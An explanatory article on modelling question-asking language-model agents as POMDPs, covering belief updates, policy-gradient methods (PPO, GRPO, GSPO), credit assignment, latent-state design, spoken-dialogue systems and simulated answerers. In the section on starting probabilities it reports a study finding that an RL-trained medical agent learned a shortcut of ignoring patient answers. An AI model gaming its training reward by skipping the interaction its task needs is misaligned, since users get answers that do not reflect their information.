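# Question-asking language-model agents modelled as partially observable Markov decision processes

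## Question-asking tasks, the POMDP and reinforcement learning

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly writes a message or command and reads the response. People give such agents many tasks without stating all the facts needed to complete them. For example, a patient might write that she has felt tired for a month and wants to know why, or a manager might ask for "the usual report" without naming the quarter. The agent must get the missing facts from an *answerer*, which may be a person, a search tool, a test environment or a second program that simulates a user.

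In a school algebra problem, by contrast, the prompt contains the equation, so there is nothing to ask about and a wrong result is an error of reasoning. With the tired patient, even flawless reasoning about the opening message leaves several diagnoses possible. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, use the term "active reasoning" for tasks in which the agent starts with too little information and has to get the rest through interaction. In one of their test tasks, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient before choosing one hypothesis from a fixed list.

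The usual mathematical model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is decades older than language models. Researchers use it to work out what a good question-asker would do and to explain why training one often goes wrong.

### A router with four possible faults

An office router has failed, and the cause is A, B, C or D. Past faults in the same router model suggest probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. The agent can pick any set of these causes and ask whether it contains the true one, as in "Is it A?" or "Is it A or C?" Each yes-or-no answer is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others. When the agent has asked enough, it names one cause and the episode ends.

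An agent that asks no questions should name A, and it will be right 40% of the time. If the answers were always correct, the agent could identify the cause with two questions, because each question would halve the number of possible causes. With one answer in ten false, no number of questions gives certainty, but the agent can get arbitrarily close to it by asking more.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave the formulation that most work on language-model agents cites. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent sees the state, acts, collects a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. A POMDP is the same except that the agent receives an observation that depends on the state instead of seeing the state itself. Åström (1965) had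 already studied this as a control problem in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*.

Written out, a POMDP is a list (S, A, Ω, T, O, R, γ). The router fills it as follows.

| Part | Meaning | In the router |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states | The four causes; the true one is the latent state, s* |
| A | Actions | 14 questions, one for each set that is neither empty nor complete, and 4 final diagnoses |
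| Ω | Possible observations | "Yes" and "no" |
| T | Transition: how actions change the state | Questions leave the cause as it was; a diagnosis ends the episode |
| O | Observation model: how probable each answer is, given state and question | "Yes" has probability 0.9 if the cause lies in the set and 0.1 if it does not |
| R | Reward | 1 for naming the true cause, 0 for naming another, 0 for every question |
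| γ | Discount: how much less a later reward counts | 1, with a cap on the number of questions |

Without the cap, the agent would have no reason ever to stop, because questions carry no penalty here and a late success counts as much as an early one. A discount factor below 1 would also give it a reason to stop. With γ = 0.95, a correct diagnosis after three questions is worth 0.95³, or about 0.86. The agent also needs the starting probabilities, which are not in the list but which some definitions add as an eighth part.

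The assumption that the state does not change suits diagnosis better than, for example, software repair. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicitly in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* to simplify the analysis. The general POMDP does not require it, and does not separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world, so a single action, such as restarting the router, can do both.

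### From the history to the belief

An agent that cannot see the state has to remember its past observations and actions. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in an office building that chooses each move from its latest observation alone, and so does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. The router agent would do even worse this way, since a "no" means nothing without the question that came before it. A language model can use the transcript as its memory, because it rereads the transcript before every turn. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly defines the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, as a function of the full history of observations and actions. Other papers are less precise. *AgentGym-RL* (2025), for example, calls its tasks POMDPs but conditions the policy on the state, which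 must be shorthand, since the agent never sees the state.

The router allows 14 questions with two possible answers each, so five turns can produce 28⁵ different histories, over 17 million. Most of the differences between these histories do not affect what the agent has learned. An agent that hears "yes" to "A or B?" and then "no" to "A?" learns the same thing as it would in the opposite order, and a "no" to "C or D?" gives it the same information as a "yes" to "A or B?".

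The belief, b, keeps the information that matters as a probability distribution over the states. Before the first question, b(A) = 0.4, b(B) = 0.3 and so on. The agent revises these values after each answer, by Bayes' rule if it reasons exactly. Kaelbling and colleagues considered a simpler summary, the single most probable state, and found it insufficient in general because an agent has to take its own uncertainty into account. With only that summary, an agent that is 41% sure of A would behave the same as one that is 99% sure, although only the second should start a repair.

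Statisticians would call the belief sufficient because, if it is correctly computed, the agent can learn nothing more about the state from past questions and answers. For the router, three numbers can therefore replace any of the 17 million transcripts without losing information about the state (the fourth follows because all four sum to 1).

In some problems, the agent needs to remember even less. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the right door gives 10 points, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, the best long-run policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard on one side two more times than on the other. The agent needs to remember only this difference, not the order or total number of sounds. When the accuracy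 of listening drops to 65%, the required difference rises to five. The tiger problem has the same structure as the router example with two causes and one question, plus a penalty for asking.

Once the belief stands in for the history, the partially observable problem becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. The actions stay the same. The transitions follow from the observation model: from the starting belief, "Is it A?" leads to one new belief with probability 0.42 (a true yes, 0.4 × 0.9, plus a false yes, 0.6 × 0.1) and to another with probability 0.58. The reward for an action is its average over the states, weighted by the belief:

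ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

Naming A at the start therefore has reward 0.4. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the agent seems to collect a reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a correct update rule, applied with a correct model of the world, makes the beliefs equal to the true probabilities, so the believed reward equals the real expected reward. An agent that raises b(A) to 0.9 without evidence will compute a reward of 0.9 for naming A but will still be right only 40% of the time. A language model has no built-in mechanism for Bayesian updating, and in both their papers Zou and colleagues treat its belief as an analytical device that is implied by the model's parameters and the transcript but can't be read off directly.

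The new MDP also shows why information has value. When no questions are left, the value of a belief is its largest entry, because the agent will name the most probable cause. This value is 0.4 at the start and 1 when the agent is certain. It is the maximum of four linear functions, one per diagnosis, so its graph is lowest in the middle, where the agent is most unsure, and rises towards the corners. Kaelbling and colleagues prove that the best achievable value keeps this bowl-like shape for any finite number of steps.

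Computing it is hard because there are so many possible plans. A complete plan must specify an opening question, what to do after "yes", what to do after "no", and so on. For the router, 224 plans ask exactly one question and then diagnose. With up to two questions, there are 727,776 plans that open with a question, and with up to three there are more than seven trillion. Most of these are useless, and good algorithms avoid generating them. But an agent whose possible actions are all the sentences of English has far too many options for exact planning, so developers train it by trial and error instead.

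### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy π according to the rewards it receives. A language model's basic action is choosing one token, which is a word or part of a word, and the probability of a whole question is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training generates complete episodes, called rollouts, scores them, and changes the model's parameters to make choices that led to high scores more probable.

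The policy gradient makes this precise. It is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the expected reward fastest, and for an agent that acts on its history h it has the form

g = E[ Σₜ Âₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The gradient term points towards parameters that make action aₜ more probable. The sign of the number in front, Âₜ, determines whether the update goes in that direction or the opposite one, and its size determines how far. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists several quantities that could serve as Âₜ. One is the total reward of the rollout, which gives the right gradient on average but a very noisy one. The advantage is a much better choice. It is the expected reward after taking action aₜ minus the value function V, which is the expected reward when the policy chooses the action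 as it usually does.

Suppose the router agent has one question left and is deciding between "Is it A?" and "Is it D?". If it asks about A, its best plan is to name A after a yes and B after a no. It succeeds when the cause is A and the answer is correct (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) or when the cause is B and the answer is correct (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27), for a total of 0.63. If it asks about D, its best plan is to name D after a yes and A after a no, which succeeds with probability 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45. A policy that picks each question half the time has a value of 0.54, so the advantage of asking about A is +0.09 and that of asking about D is −0.09.

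Nobody hands the learner these numbers. In practice it sees a few rollouts and must estimate them, usually with a learned approximation of V. The building block is the one-step residual,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

which compares the estimated prospects after the action, plus any reward on the way, with the estimated prospects before it. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the residuals from step t to the end with shrinking weights:

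Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the estimate gives to later steps. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the next step, so its accuracy depends on the value function. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the (discounted) rewards that actually followed minus V(hₜ). That estimate is unbiased even if the value function is poor, but chance in all the later steps makes it noisy. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise, because more samples can compensate for noise, while a biased learner can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

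The choice of λ can determine whether training encourages or discourages a question. In a hypothetical episode, the agent asks two questions and then gives a diagnosis. The value function estimates its chance of success at 0.5 initially, 0.6 after the first answer and 0.8 after the second. The agent then names the wrong cause and receives a reward of 0. With γ = 1, the residuals are +0.1, +0.2 and −0.8. The first question's advantage is +0.1 at λ = 0, exactly 0 at λ = 0.5 and −0.5 at λ = 1. At λ = 1, training would therefore make the agent less likely to ask the first question again, even though it improved the agent's estimated chance of success. Zou and colleagues (2025) note that practitioners often set γλ close to 1 for long agent tasks.

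#### PPO, GRPO and GSPO

Three algorithms are often used to train question-asking agents. They differ in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of each update.

The oldest is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. A learner would like to take several steps on the same batch of rollouts, but after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced them. PPO tracks the drift with a ratio w, the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and maximises

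min( wÂ, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good action's probability once it has risen by 20%, and decreases in a bad action's probability once it has fallen by 20%. Because of the minimum, a change in the wrong direction still counts in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with this clipping averaged 0.82, while the same method without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39. PPO estimates the advantages using GAE, with a value function that it trains alongside the policy.

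For language models that value function is a burden. It is typically a second network about as large as the policy, and the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to learn accurate values for all the tokens before. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed it. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline:

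Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of output i gets this same number. The objective keeps the clipped ratio and includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The original experiments used groups of 64 outputs per question, and training raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an output's advantage is measured only against the other outputs in its group.

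Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) changes GRPO's importance ratio but keeps its advantage. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO corrects for drift token by token even though the reward belongs to the whole output. Each correction rests on a single sampled token, which adds noise that builds up over long responses. GSPO instead uses one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios, and clips whole responses. In their experiments, it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned more efficiently. It is less clear why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO without the sequence-level weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the clipping is the useful part. This dispute is secondary for an agent that asks questions,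 because standard GSPO still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Zheng and colleagues also propose a variant for settings such as multi-turn training that accepts a different advantage for each token, but users have to supply those advantages themselves.

### Many turns and one reward

Much of this machinery was developed for single-turn tasks. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the older kind of training as a decision process reduced to one step, in which the state is the prompt, the action is the response, and the episode then ends. An agent task has many steps, and each new observation depends on the agent's earlier actions, but the reward is often still a single number at the end. In *AgentGym-RL*, the environment gives a score between 0 and 1 after the last turn.

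Suppose GRPO is run on the router with a group of eight rollouts, all with the true cause A, and six name A while two do not. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. In one of the failures, the agent asked "A or B?", received a yes, then asked "A?" and by chance received a false no. Both questions were sensible, yet both get −1.73. In one of the successes, the agent asked about D three times and then named A because A was the most likely cause from the start. Its three nearly worthless questions each get +0.58. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

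Luck of this kind averages out over enough rollouts, since good questions lead to success more often, but the number of rollouts needed can be large. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, however many decisions the episode contains. Schulman and colleagues observed in 2015 that the noise in the policy gradient grows with the length of the episode, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. Working out which decisions deserve the reward is the credit assignment problem, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) confirms from the recent literature that final-only rewards make it harder as interactions lengthen. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) work with agents that make tens or hundreds of tool calls. They stress that failed rollouts may contain many useful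 actions, all of which receive the same negative advantage as the mistake that caused the failure.

In their 2026 paper, Zou and colleagues write the probability of a rollout as a product of three kinds of factor: the agent's choice of each question, the answerer's reply, and the agent's revision of its belief. The replies do not depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient, leaving a sum of terms for action selection and terms for belief tracking, all multiplied by one final reward. An excellent question therefore receives no more reward than a pointless one if the agent misreads the answer. This problem underlies the training failure they call information self-locking.

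Several groups have tried to divide the credit more finely. Turn-PPO, as the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes it, treats a complete response and the feedback to it as one action, so the value function estimates values for a handful of turns rather than thousands of tokens. *VETTA* (2026) estimates value separately for turns and for tokens, to identify both which messages helped and which choices within them did. *TreeHCA* (2026) calculates a turn's advantage from the outcomes of the continuations that branch off from it, which is close to the definition of an advantage but requires enough branches at the turns that matter.

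All of these add information that the final reward does not contain, from a learned value function or from extra rollouts. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) describes this as the field's prevailing answer, which assumes that training mainly lacks a better idea of where the progress happened. The paper argues for a simpler default, which is to spread the credit evenly over the turns. It studies tool-using agents whose reward comes from a program that inspects the final state of a database or file system. In 98% of real rollouts, all the visible progress came at a single turn, the last batch of changes, so any per-turn reward based on that progress would have put all the credit there. When the learner had no new information and could only redistribute the same final advantage, spreading it evenly worked better than concentrating it by rules of thumb. The paper concludes that the structure of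 such tasks forces this default. The router is an extreme case. The agent's questions do not change the router, so a program that monitored only the device would detect no change until the diagnosis, and any progress before then is in the agent's belief.

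## The hidden state: deciding what the agent does not know

The router example came with a list of four causes, but a patient's first message or a request for "the usual report" has no such list. The task designer has to decide which unknown facts make up the latent state, s*, what values they can take, and how probable each value is at the start.

### How much detail the state needs

The state must contain everything that affects the answers or whether the final result is right. It needs no other detail. The designer can treat two situations as one state if they give the same answer probabilities for every question and the same reward for every final response, and no action will ever make them differ in these respects.

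If a designer groups the router's causes into hardware faults (A or B) and software faults (C or D), an agent that learns the right group with certainty still has to guess within it. It will name the more likely cause in that group, A or C, and be right 60% of the time.

Leaving out a fact that affects the answers causes a subtler error. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that the person answering has misunderstood what "A" means and will answer "Is it A?" wrongly every time, and that the person otherwise answers correctly. The agent asks three times and gets a yes each time. If its state contains only the cause, it treats the answers as independent evidence and raises b(A) from 0.4 to 0.998. But the second and third answers were bound to repeat the first, so the correct value is 0.857. Adding the misunderstanding to the state fixes this but doubles the number of states from four to eight.

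MediQ has a similar gap. Its fixed list of hypotheses is a natural state space, but the simulated patient's answers reveal individual clinical facts, such as which medicines the patient takes, and two patients with the same correct hypothesis can answer differently. A belief over the hypotheses is enough to choose the final response, but updating that belief exactly after each answer would also require the clinical facts.

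Too much detail in the state makes the belief harder to compute. Ten irrelevant yes-or-no facts about the router would turn 4 states into 4,096 without changing any decision. Too much detail can also hide the agent's progress. Suppose the designer splits cause A into two equally likely variants that produce the same answers and need the same repair. If one of them is the true state, b(s*) can never rise above 0.5, even if the agent knows everything it needs to choose the repair.

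A language model is also uncertain about things that make poor latent states. *Position* (2026), which argues that systems of agents should follow Bayesian principles, favours modelling uncertainty about facts of the task rather than about the model's parameters. It also separates uncertainty about the task from uncertainty about the next token. A model can assign similar probabilities to the wordings "It's A" and "The cause is A" even when it assigns a high probability to diagnosis A, or it can write a fluent sentence stating a diagnosis that the evidence barely supports.

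### Seven tasks, three kinds of state space

Zou and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the first four tasks below, which they adapted from two puzzle collections, AR-Bench and Multi-Turn Puzzles. The last row is based on *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, in which Li, Wu and Meng (2026) train a model to ask about ambiguous queries.

| Task | Latent state | Question | Answer | Reward or final score |
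|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | A number with no repeated digit | A guess | How many digits are in the right place, and how many are right but misplaced | Exact match |
| Circuit identification | Which candidate circuits are the hidden ones | A binary input to one hidden circuit | The circuit's output, 0 or 1 | Exact match |
| Situation puzzles | The story behind a paradoxical scene | A yes-or-no question | Yes, no or unknown | Word overlap with the true story |
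| Preference estimation | The weight a user gives to each attribute of a film | A comparison of two films | Yes, no or equal | 1 if the estimated weights are close enough to the true ones |
| MediQ | The correct hypothesis about a patient | A question to the patient | Clinical facts, or no information | Correct choice from the list |
| Twenty Questions | A secret object | A yes-or-no question | Yes or no | Naming the object within 20 questions |
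| Clarifying a request | What the user meant | A clarifying question | The user's reply | Word overlap with the reference answer |

Number guessing and circuit identification have finite state spaces that a program can list. The original number game hides four different digits, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 states. The training version is much smaller because it uses three or four digits from a set of four or five, and the prompt includes the first guess and its answer. In one configuration, the hidden number has four digits drawn from five, and the first guess has three digits in place and none misplaced. The hidden number must therefore match the guess except for one digit, which is replaced by the unused fifth digit. The replacement can be in any of four positions, so four candidates remain. Across all nine configurations, the agent starts with between two and nine candidates.

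In such a space, a program can calculate the exact belief and the expected effect of every question. Number guessing is especially simple because the answers are always correct and the candidates are equally likely, so b(s*) is one divided by the number of candidates left. Circuit identification has at most 100 states in training (two hidden circuits with ten candidates each) and at most 10,000 in the hardest test (four hidden circuits).

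In preference estimation, the state space is continuous because the hidden state is a vector of weights that can be any numbers in a range. The user prefers the film with the higher weighted sum of attribute scores. Any single weight vector has probability zero, so a density or a distance has to replace b(s*). Exact reasoning is still partly possible, because each answer rules out all the vectors on one side of a plane, and a program can track the remaining region or draw samples from it. Zou and colleagues have the agent write down an estimate every turn, and they compare its direction with the true vector's. They can ignore the vector's length because doubling every weight would not change any answer.

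An estimate counts as correct if its cosine similarity to the truth exceeds 0.88, an angle of less than about 28 degrees. Choosing the threshold is also a decision about how much detail to require. Agents trained with PPO succeeded 55% of the time at 0.85, 42% at 0.88 and only 4% at 0.95, where successes were too rare for them to learn from.

Situation puzzles have an open space, because nobody can list every story that might explain a strange scene. A program therefore can't compute the exact belief or count the remaining candidates. Zou and colleagues instead treat repeated "unknown" replies from the judge as a sign that the questions are probably unproductive. A program can also compare the final story with the true one, or measure how much a reply changes the probability a language model assigns to the known correct answer. All of these methods need a judge or a reference answer, which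 a deployed agent would lack. Untrained reasoning models did much better on the two tasks whose possible answers can be listed than on situation puzzles and preference estimation.

Some tasks fit more than one category. Twenty Questions has a finite state space if the players agree on a list of objects, and twenty error-free yes-or-no answers can then distinguish up to 1,048,576 of them. If any object is allowed, the space is open. Clarification tasks also vary. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a question asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019, so there are two plausible states. In *IntentRL* (2026), an agent questions a user before a long research task, and the hidden state is the user's complete intent, which has no natural list of values. That paper puts the user's replies under the transition T, but in the standard definition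 they belong to the observation model, because a reply reveals the intent without changing it.

### Where the starting probabilities come from

The prior can mean how often each state occurs among the tasks or the probability the model assigns to each state before it gets an answer, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a model was trained on many forum posts about cause D and starts with 0.7 for D and 0.1 for each of the others, while the true frequencies are still 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it cannot ask anything, it names D and is right 10% of the time, instead of the 40% it would get by naming the most common cause.

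Answers quickly correct a bad prior. After a yes to "Is it A?", the model gives A a probability of 0.5, where the correct value is 0.857. After a second, independent yes, it gives 0.9, where the correct value is 0.982. Each yes multiplies the odds of A by nine, and the bad prior understated those odds by a factor of six, so one extra yes more than makes up for the error. However, no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero. A model has much the same problem in an open space if it never generates the true explanation.

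Benchmarks have priors too, and an agent can learn them in training. The number-guessing data contain each pairing of a first guess and a compatible secret exactly once, so no candidate is more likely than another. Clarification data are less balanced. In the three collections that Li and colleagues use, the share of ambiguous queries is 16% in PACIFIC, 22% in AbgCoQA and 79% in AmbigNQ. Before reading a query, an agent should therefore expect it to be clear in PACIFIC and ambiguous in AmbigNQ, and a habit of asking that suits one of these collections will be wrong for the other.

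Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how far an agent can get on its starting judgement by replacing every patient answer in MediQ with "Unknown". This cut accuracy from 41.25% to 30.5% before reinforcement learning and from 61% to 55.5% after it, so most of the trained agent's success did not depend on what the patient said. The trained agent also kept its first judgement more often (92.8% against 78.7% on their consistency measure). They interpret this as a shortcut that avoids interaction. Part of the gain could also come from a better prior, since the opening description makes some hypotheses more likely. A better prior would help with similar patients, but a different clinic may see other diseases, and an agent that ignores answers cannot correct for the change.

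### How spoken-dialogue systems divided the state

Designers of telephone and voice assistants faced these choices long before language models. Their systems made many speech recognition errors. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a review by Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), reports word error rates of 15% to 30% in noisy places such as cars. The review describes a state with three parts, which Williams and Young had already used in 2007. The user's goal, g, is what the caller wants, such as a cheap hotel in the north of town. The user act, u, is what the caller really said in the latest turn, not the speech recogniser's output. The dialogue history, h, records relevant earlier events, such as whether the caller has confirmed the area.

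After the system's action a and a new recogniser output o′, the belief becomes

b′(g′, u′, h′) ∝ Σ P(o′ | u′) P(u′ | g′, a) P(g′ | g, a) P(h′ | g′, u′, h, a) b(g, h)

where primes mark the new values and the sum runs over the old goals and histories. The four conditional probabilities describe, in order, recognition errors, what a caller with that goal would say, changes of goal, and how the record grows. Typed text removes most of the need for the first, and a language model's transcript holds the history. That leaves the goal, which is why papers on clarification often have the user's intent as the only hidden variable. *U-Fold* (2026) divides the state differently, into a user part and a database part, because its agent both talks to people and operates tools.

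Even with three parts, the state space was too big. Young and colleagues note that a moderately sized system can easily have more than 10¹⁰ states. One solution was to add detail as the conversation went on. Young, Schatzmann and colleagues, in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, group states into partitions and keep one probability for each partition. For the router, the system would start with a single partition containing all four causes. When the agent asks "Is it A?", the partition splits into A, with probability 0.4, and everything else, with 0.6. The system separates B from C only when the conversation gives it a reason to. The number of partitions can still grow exponentially with the length of the dialogue, so practical systems merge the unlikely ones, at the risk of losing a correct value whose probability is spread over many partitions.

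The other solution was to track each part of the goal separately and ignore most connections between the parts. One tourist-information system assumes that the type of venue affects the probable area and kind of food, but that area and food are otherwise independent. This method can keep a probability for every value, but it misses some real connections between values. Partitions preserve those connections but cover only the more likely goals.

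These systems also had to choose how fine a distinction to make when picking an action. Many reduced the belief to a few features and grouped similar feature values into grid points, with a separate action value for each point. The system overfitted its training dialogues if it had too many points, and treated situations that needed different actions as the same if it had too few. For a system with five features and ten actions, 750 to 1,000 points were enough after about 100,000 simulated dialogues.

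### When the hidden fact changes

The dialogue equation has a term for changes of goal, P(g′ | g, a), but the partition-based systems normally assumed that the goal stayed constant. *IntentRL* and both papers by Zou and colleagues make the same assumption. It is safe when the goal is a secret number, but a person planning a trip may change the destination halfway through.

If the state can change, old answers become weaker evidence about the current state. Suppose the router agent has heard one yes to "Is it A?" and holds b(A) = 0.857. Before its next question, there is a 10% chance that a different fault has replaced the current one, with the other three equally likely. The agent should then lower b(A) to 0.776, even with no new answer. An agent that assumes a fixed state will keep 0.857, and after many answers it will be slow to notice a change.

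*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested language models on conversations in which the user's intent changes. It describes the intent as a task, such as finding a restaurant, plus details, such as the city. The user can reveal a detail, revise one (New York becomes Brooklyn) or switch to a related task, such as booking a table. Only revisions and switches break the assumption of a fixed state, because a detail revealed late was already part of the intent.

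They built the conversations backwards from existing benchmark problems. Each conversation ends at the original problem, so the original answer key or test program can score the result. A language model wrote the earlier tasks and the details that the user later corrects, and checks removed examples where these additions changed the final answer. They sampled 200 school maths problems from GSM8K, 100 database queries from BIRD-SQL, 100 searches from BrowseComp+ and 50 software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified. The main test used two events of each kind, spread over up to seven turns.

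All nine models did worse on the maths problems, by 16 to 22 percentage points. On the database queries, the losses ranged from 3 to 23 points. The results for GPT 5.5 show which events did the damage (accuracy in %):

| Events before the final answer | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the whole task in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two details revealed late | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
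| Two details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Tack and colleagues say the switch is consistently the hardest event. That holds for maths and database queries, but in search, late details hurt GPT 5.5 far more than the switch did, even though the intent never changed. The software results are also hard to interpret, because each task is worth two points and three other models fell to zero. GPT 5.1, at least, fell to zero because it used up its 100 tool calls per turn. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which tended to hit this limit, got 200 calls, and DeepSeek's score did not drop.

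A control experiment separates the effect of changes of intent from the effect of conversation length. GPT 5.1 solved 98% of the maths problems when they were given in a single message, and 87% after four turns that included one event of each kind. With three more turns that only repeated earlier content, it solved 87.5%. When those three turns introduced new events instead, it solved 82%.

Part of the difficulty is tracking the user's intent. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state the current intent, it was right 98% of the time after two late details, 96% after two revisions and 82% after two switches. But tracking is not the only difficulty. On database queries with two switches, GPT 5.5's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when each message included a correct summary of the current intent, still below the 80% it reached without a conversation. Training can help with both. Fewer than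 50 steps of GRPO on changing maths problems raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 64% to 76% without reducing its accuracy on ordinary problems.

The test is easier than real life in one way, because the scripted user announces each change, often with words like "Wait, I need to correct that". This wording also raises the question of whether the hidden state has changed or the earlier answer was wrong. A user who now prefers Brooklyn has changed the state, while a user who mixed up two numbers, as in the router example, had the same intent all along and gave a false answer. The agent should adopt the new value in both cases, but the second user's mistake is also a reason to double-check the other details.

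### When another model fits better

A POMDP assumes that there is one decision-maker and that the agent's designer can write down the transition and observation probabilities. Related models drop one of these assumptions.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP describes an agent that doesn't know the rules of its environment. The agent holds a belief over the unknown parameters and treats that belief as part of its state. *Align While Search* (2025) applies the idea to agents in simulated homes, where the unknown parameters may be the layout of objects or the chance that an action works. In the router example, the agent might not know whether answers are correct 90% or 60% of the time. Combining these two possible accuracies with the four causes gives eight hidden states, so the problem is still mathematically a POMDP. The separate name is useful when the unknown is a rule that affects every later step.

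*Beyond Markovian* (2025) uses Bayes-adaptive learning for reasoning problems in which there is nobody to ask. The model favours actions that do well on average across several candidate MDPs. *ECHO* (2026), which introduces its own variant called an Epistemic Decision Process, distinguishes such problems from question-asking. In reasoning problems, the belief changes as the model writes out its reasoning, while a question-asking agent learns about an outside fact from outside observations.

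A decentralised POMDP suits tasks in which the user also acts. Each participant has separate actions and observations, and all share one reward. For example, a technician might see the router's lights and press its buttons while the agent reads its logs. The agent then needs beliefs about what the technician has seen and will do next, as well as about the fault, because its best action depends on all of these. If the designer fixes the technician's behaviour in advance, the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP with the technician as part of the environment. Li and colleagues' simulated user is fixed in this way, so they do not need a decentralised POMDP.

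In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share a reward function that only the human knows. The hidden state is what the person values, and every human action is potential evidence about it. Early studies used at most about ten possible reward functions, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. In preference estimation, the hidden state is also what a person values, but the user answers comparisons by a fixed rule, so an ordinary POMDP is enough.

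The game matters when people choose their words with the assistant in mind. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the meaning of a human action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with other goals. Suppose a manager asks for "the usual report", and the current and previous quarters are equally likely. If the manager leaves out the quarter 90% of the time when wanting the current one but only 20% of the time when wanting the previous one, the omission raises the probability of the current quarter to 82%. If the manager never names the quarter, the omission gives no information about which one they want. A manager who learns that the assistant assumes the current quarter may start leaving out the quarter more often, which changes the observation model.

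Some assistance games also let the hidden preference change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a new preference in every round. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the agent can learn nothing about the true reward until a certain time, when it learns everything. Questions are useless before then, and the best policy balances current expected reward against the agent's ability to pursue the true goal once it is revealed.

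## The answers: observation models and simulated users

The router's observation model fits in one line of a table, but the observation model is never written down in most training set-ups. When a developer has a second language model play the patient, that model's parameters, prompt and sampling settings determine the probability of each reply, O(o | s, a), even if nobody calculates it. Reinforcement learning needs only sampled replies, but the agent still adapts to the probabilities they are drawn from.

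A router agent trained with an answerer that is always right can learn to ask "A or B?" and "A or C?" and then name the one cause that fits both answers. With an answerer that is right 90% of the time, this strategy finds the cause 81% of the time. With one that is right 60% of the time, it finds the cause only 36% of the time, which is worse than naming A without asking anything.

### Programs, language models, search tools and people

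A program that knows the secret can compute each answer by a rule. The designer then knows the observation model exactly, but the questions must have a fixed form, such as a guessed number or a comparison of two films. (An answerer that never errs also breaks an assumption in the proofs of Zou and colleagues (2025), that every answer has a positive probability in every state.)

A language model prompted with the secret can answer questions in any wording, but a designer can learn its error rate only by testing it. A search tool returns documents, so its observation model depends on the wording of the query and the contents of the index. If the only relevant page is out of date, the tool will return the same outdated fact every time. People differ in what they know and how much they volunteer, and paying them for the thousands of conversations a training run needs is expensive.

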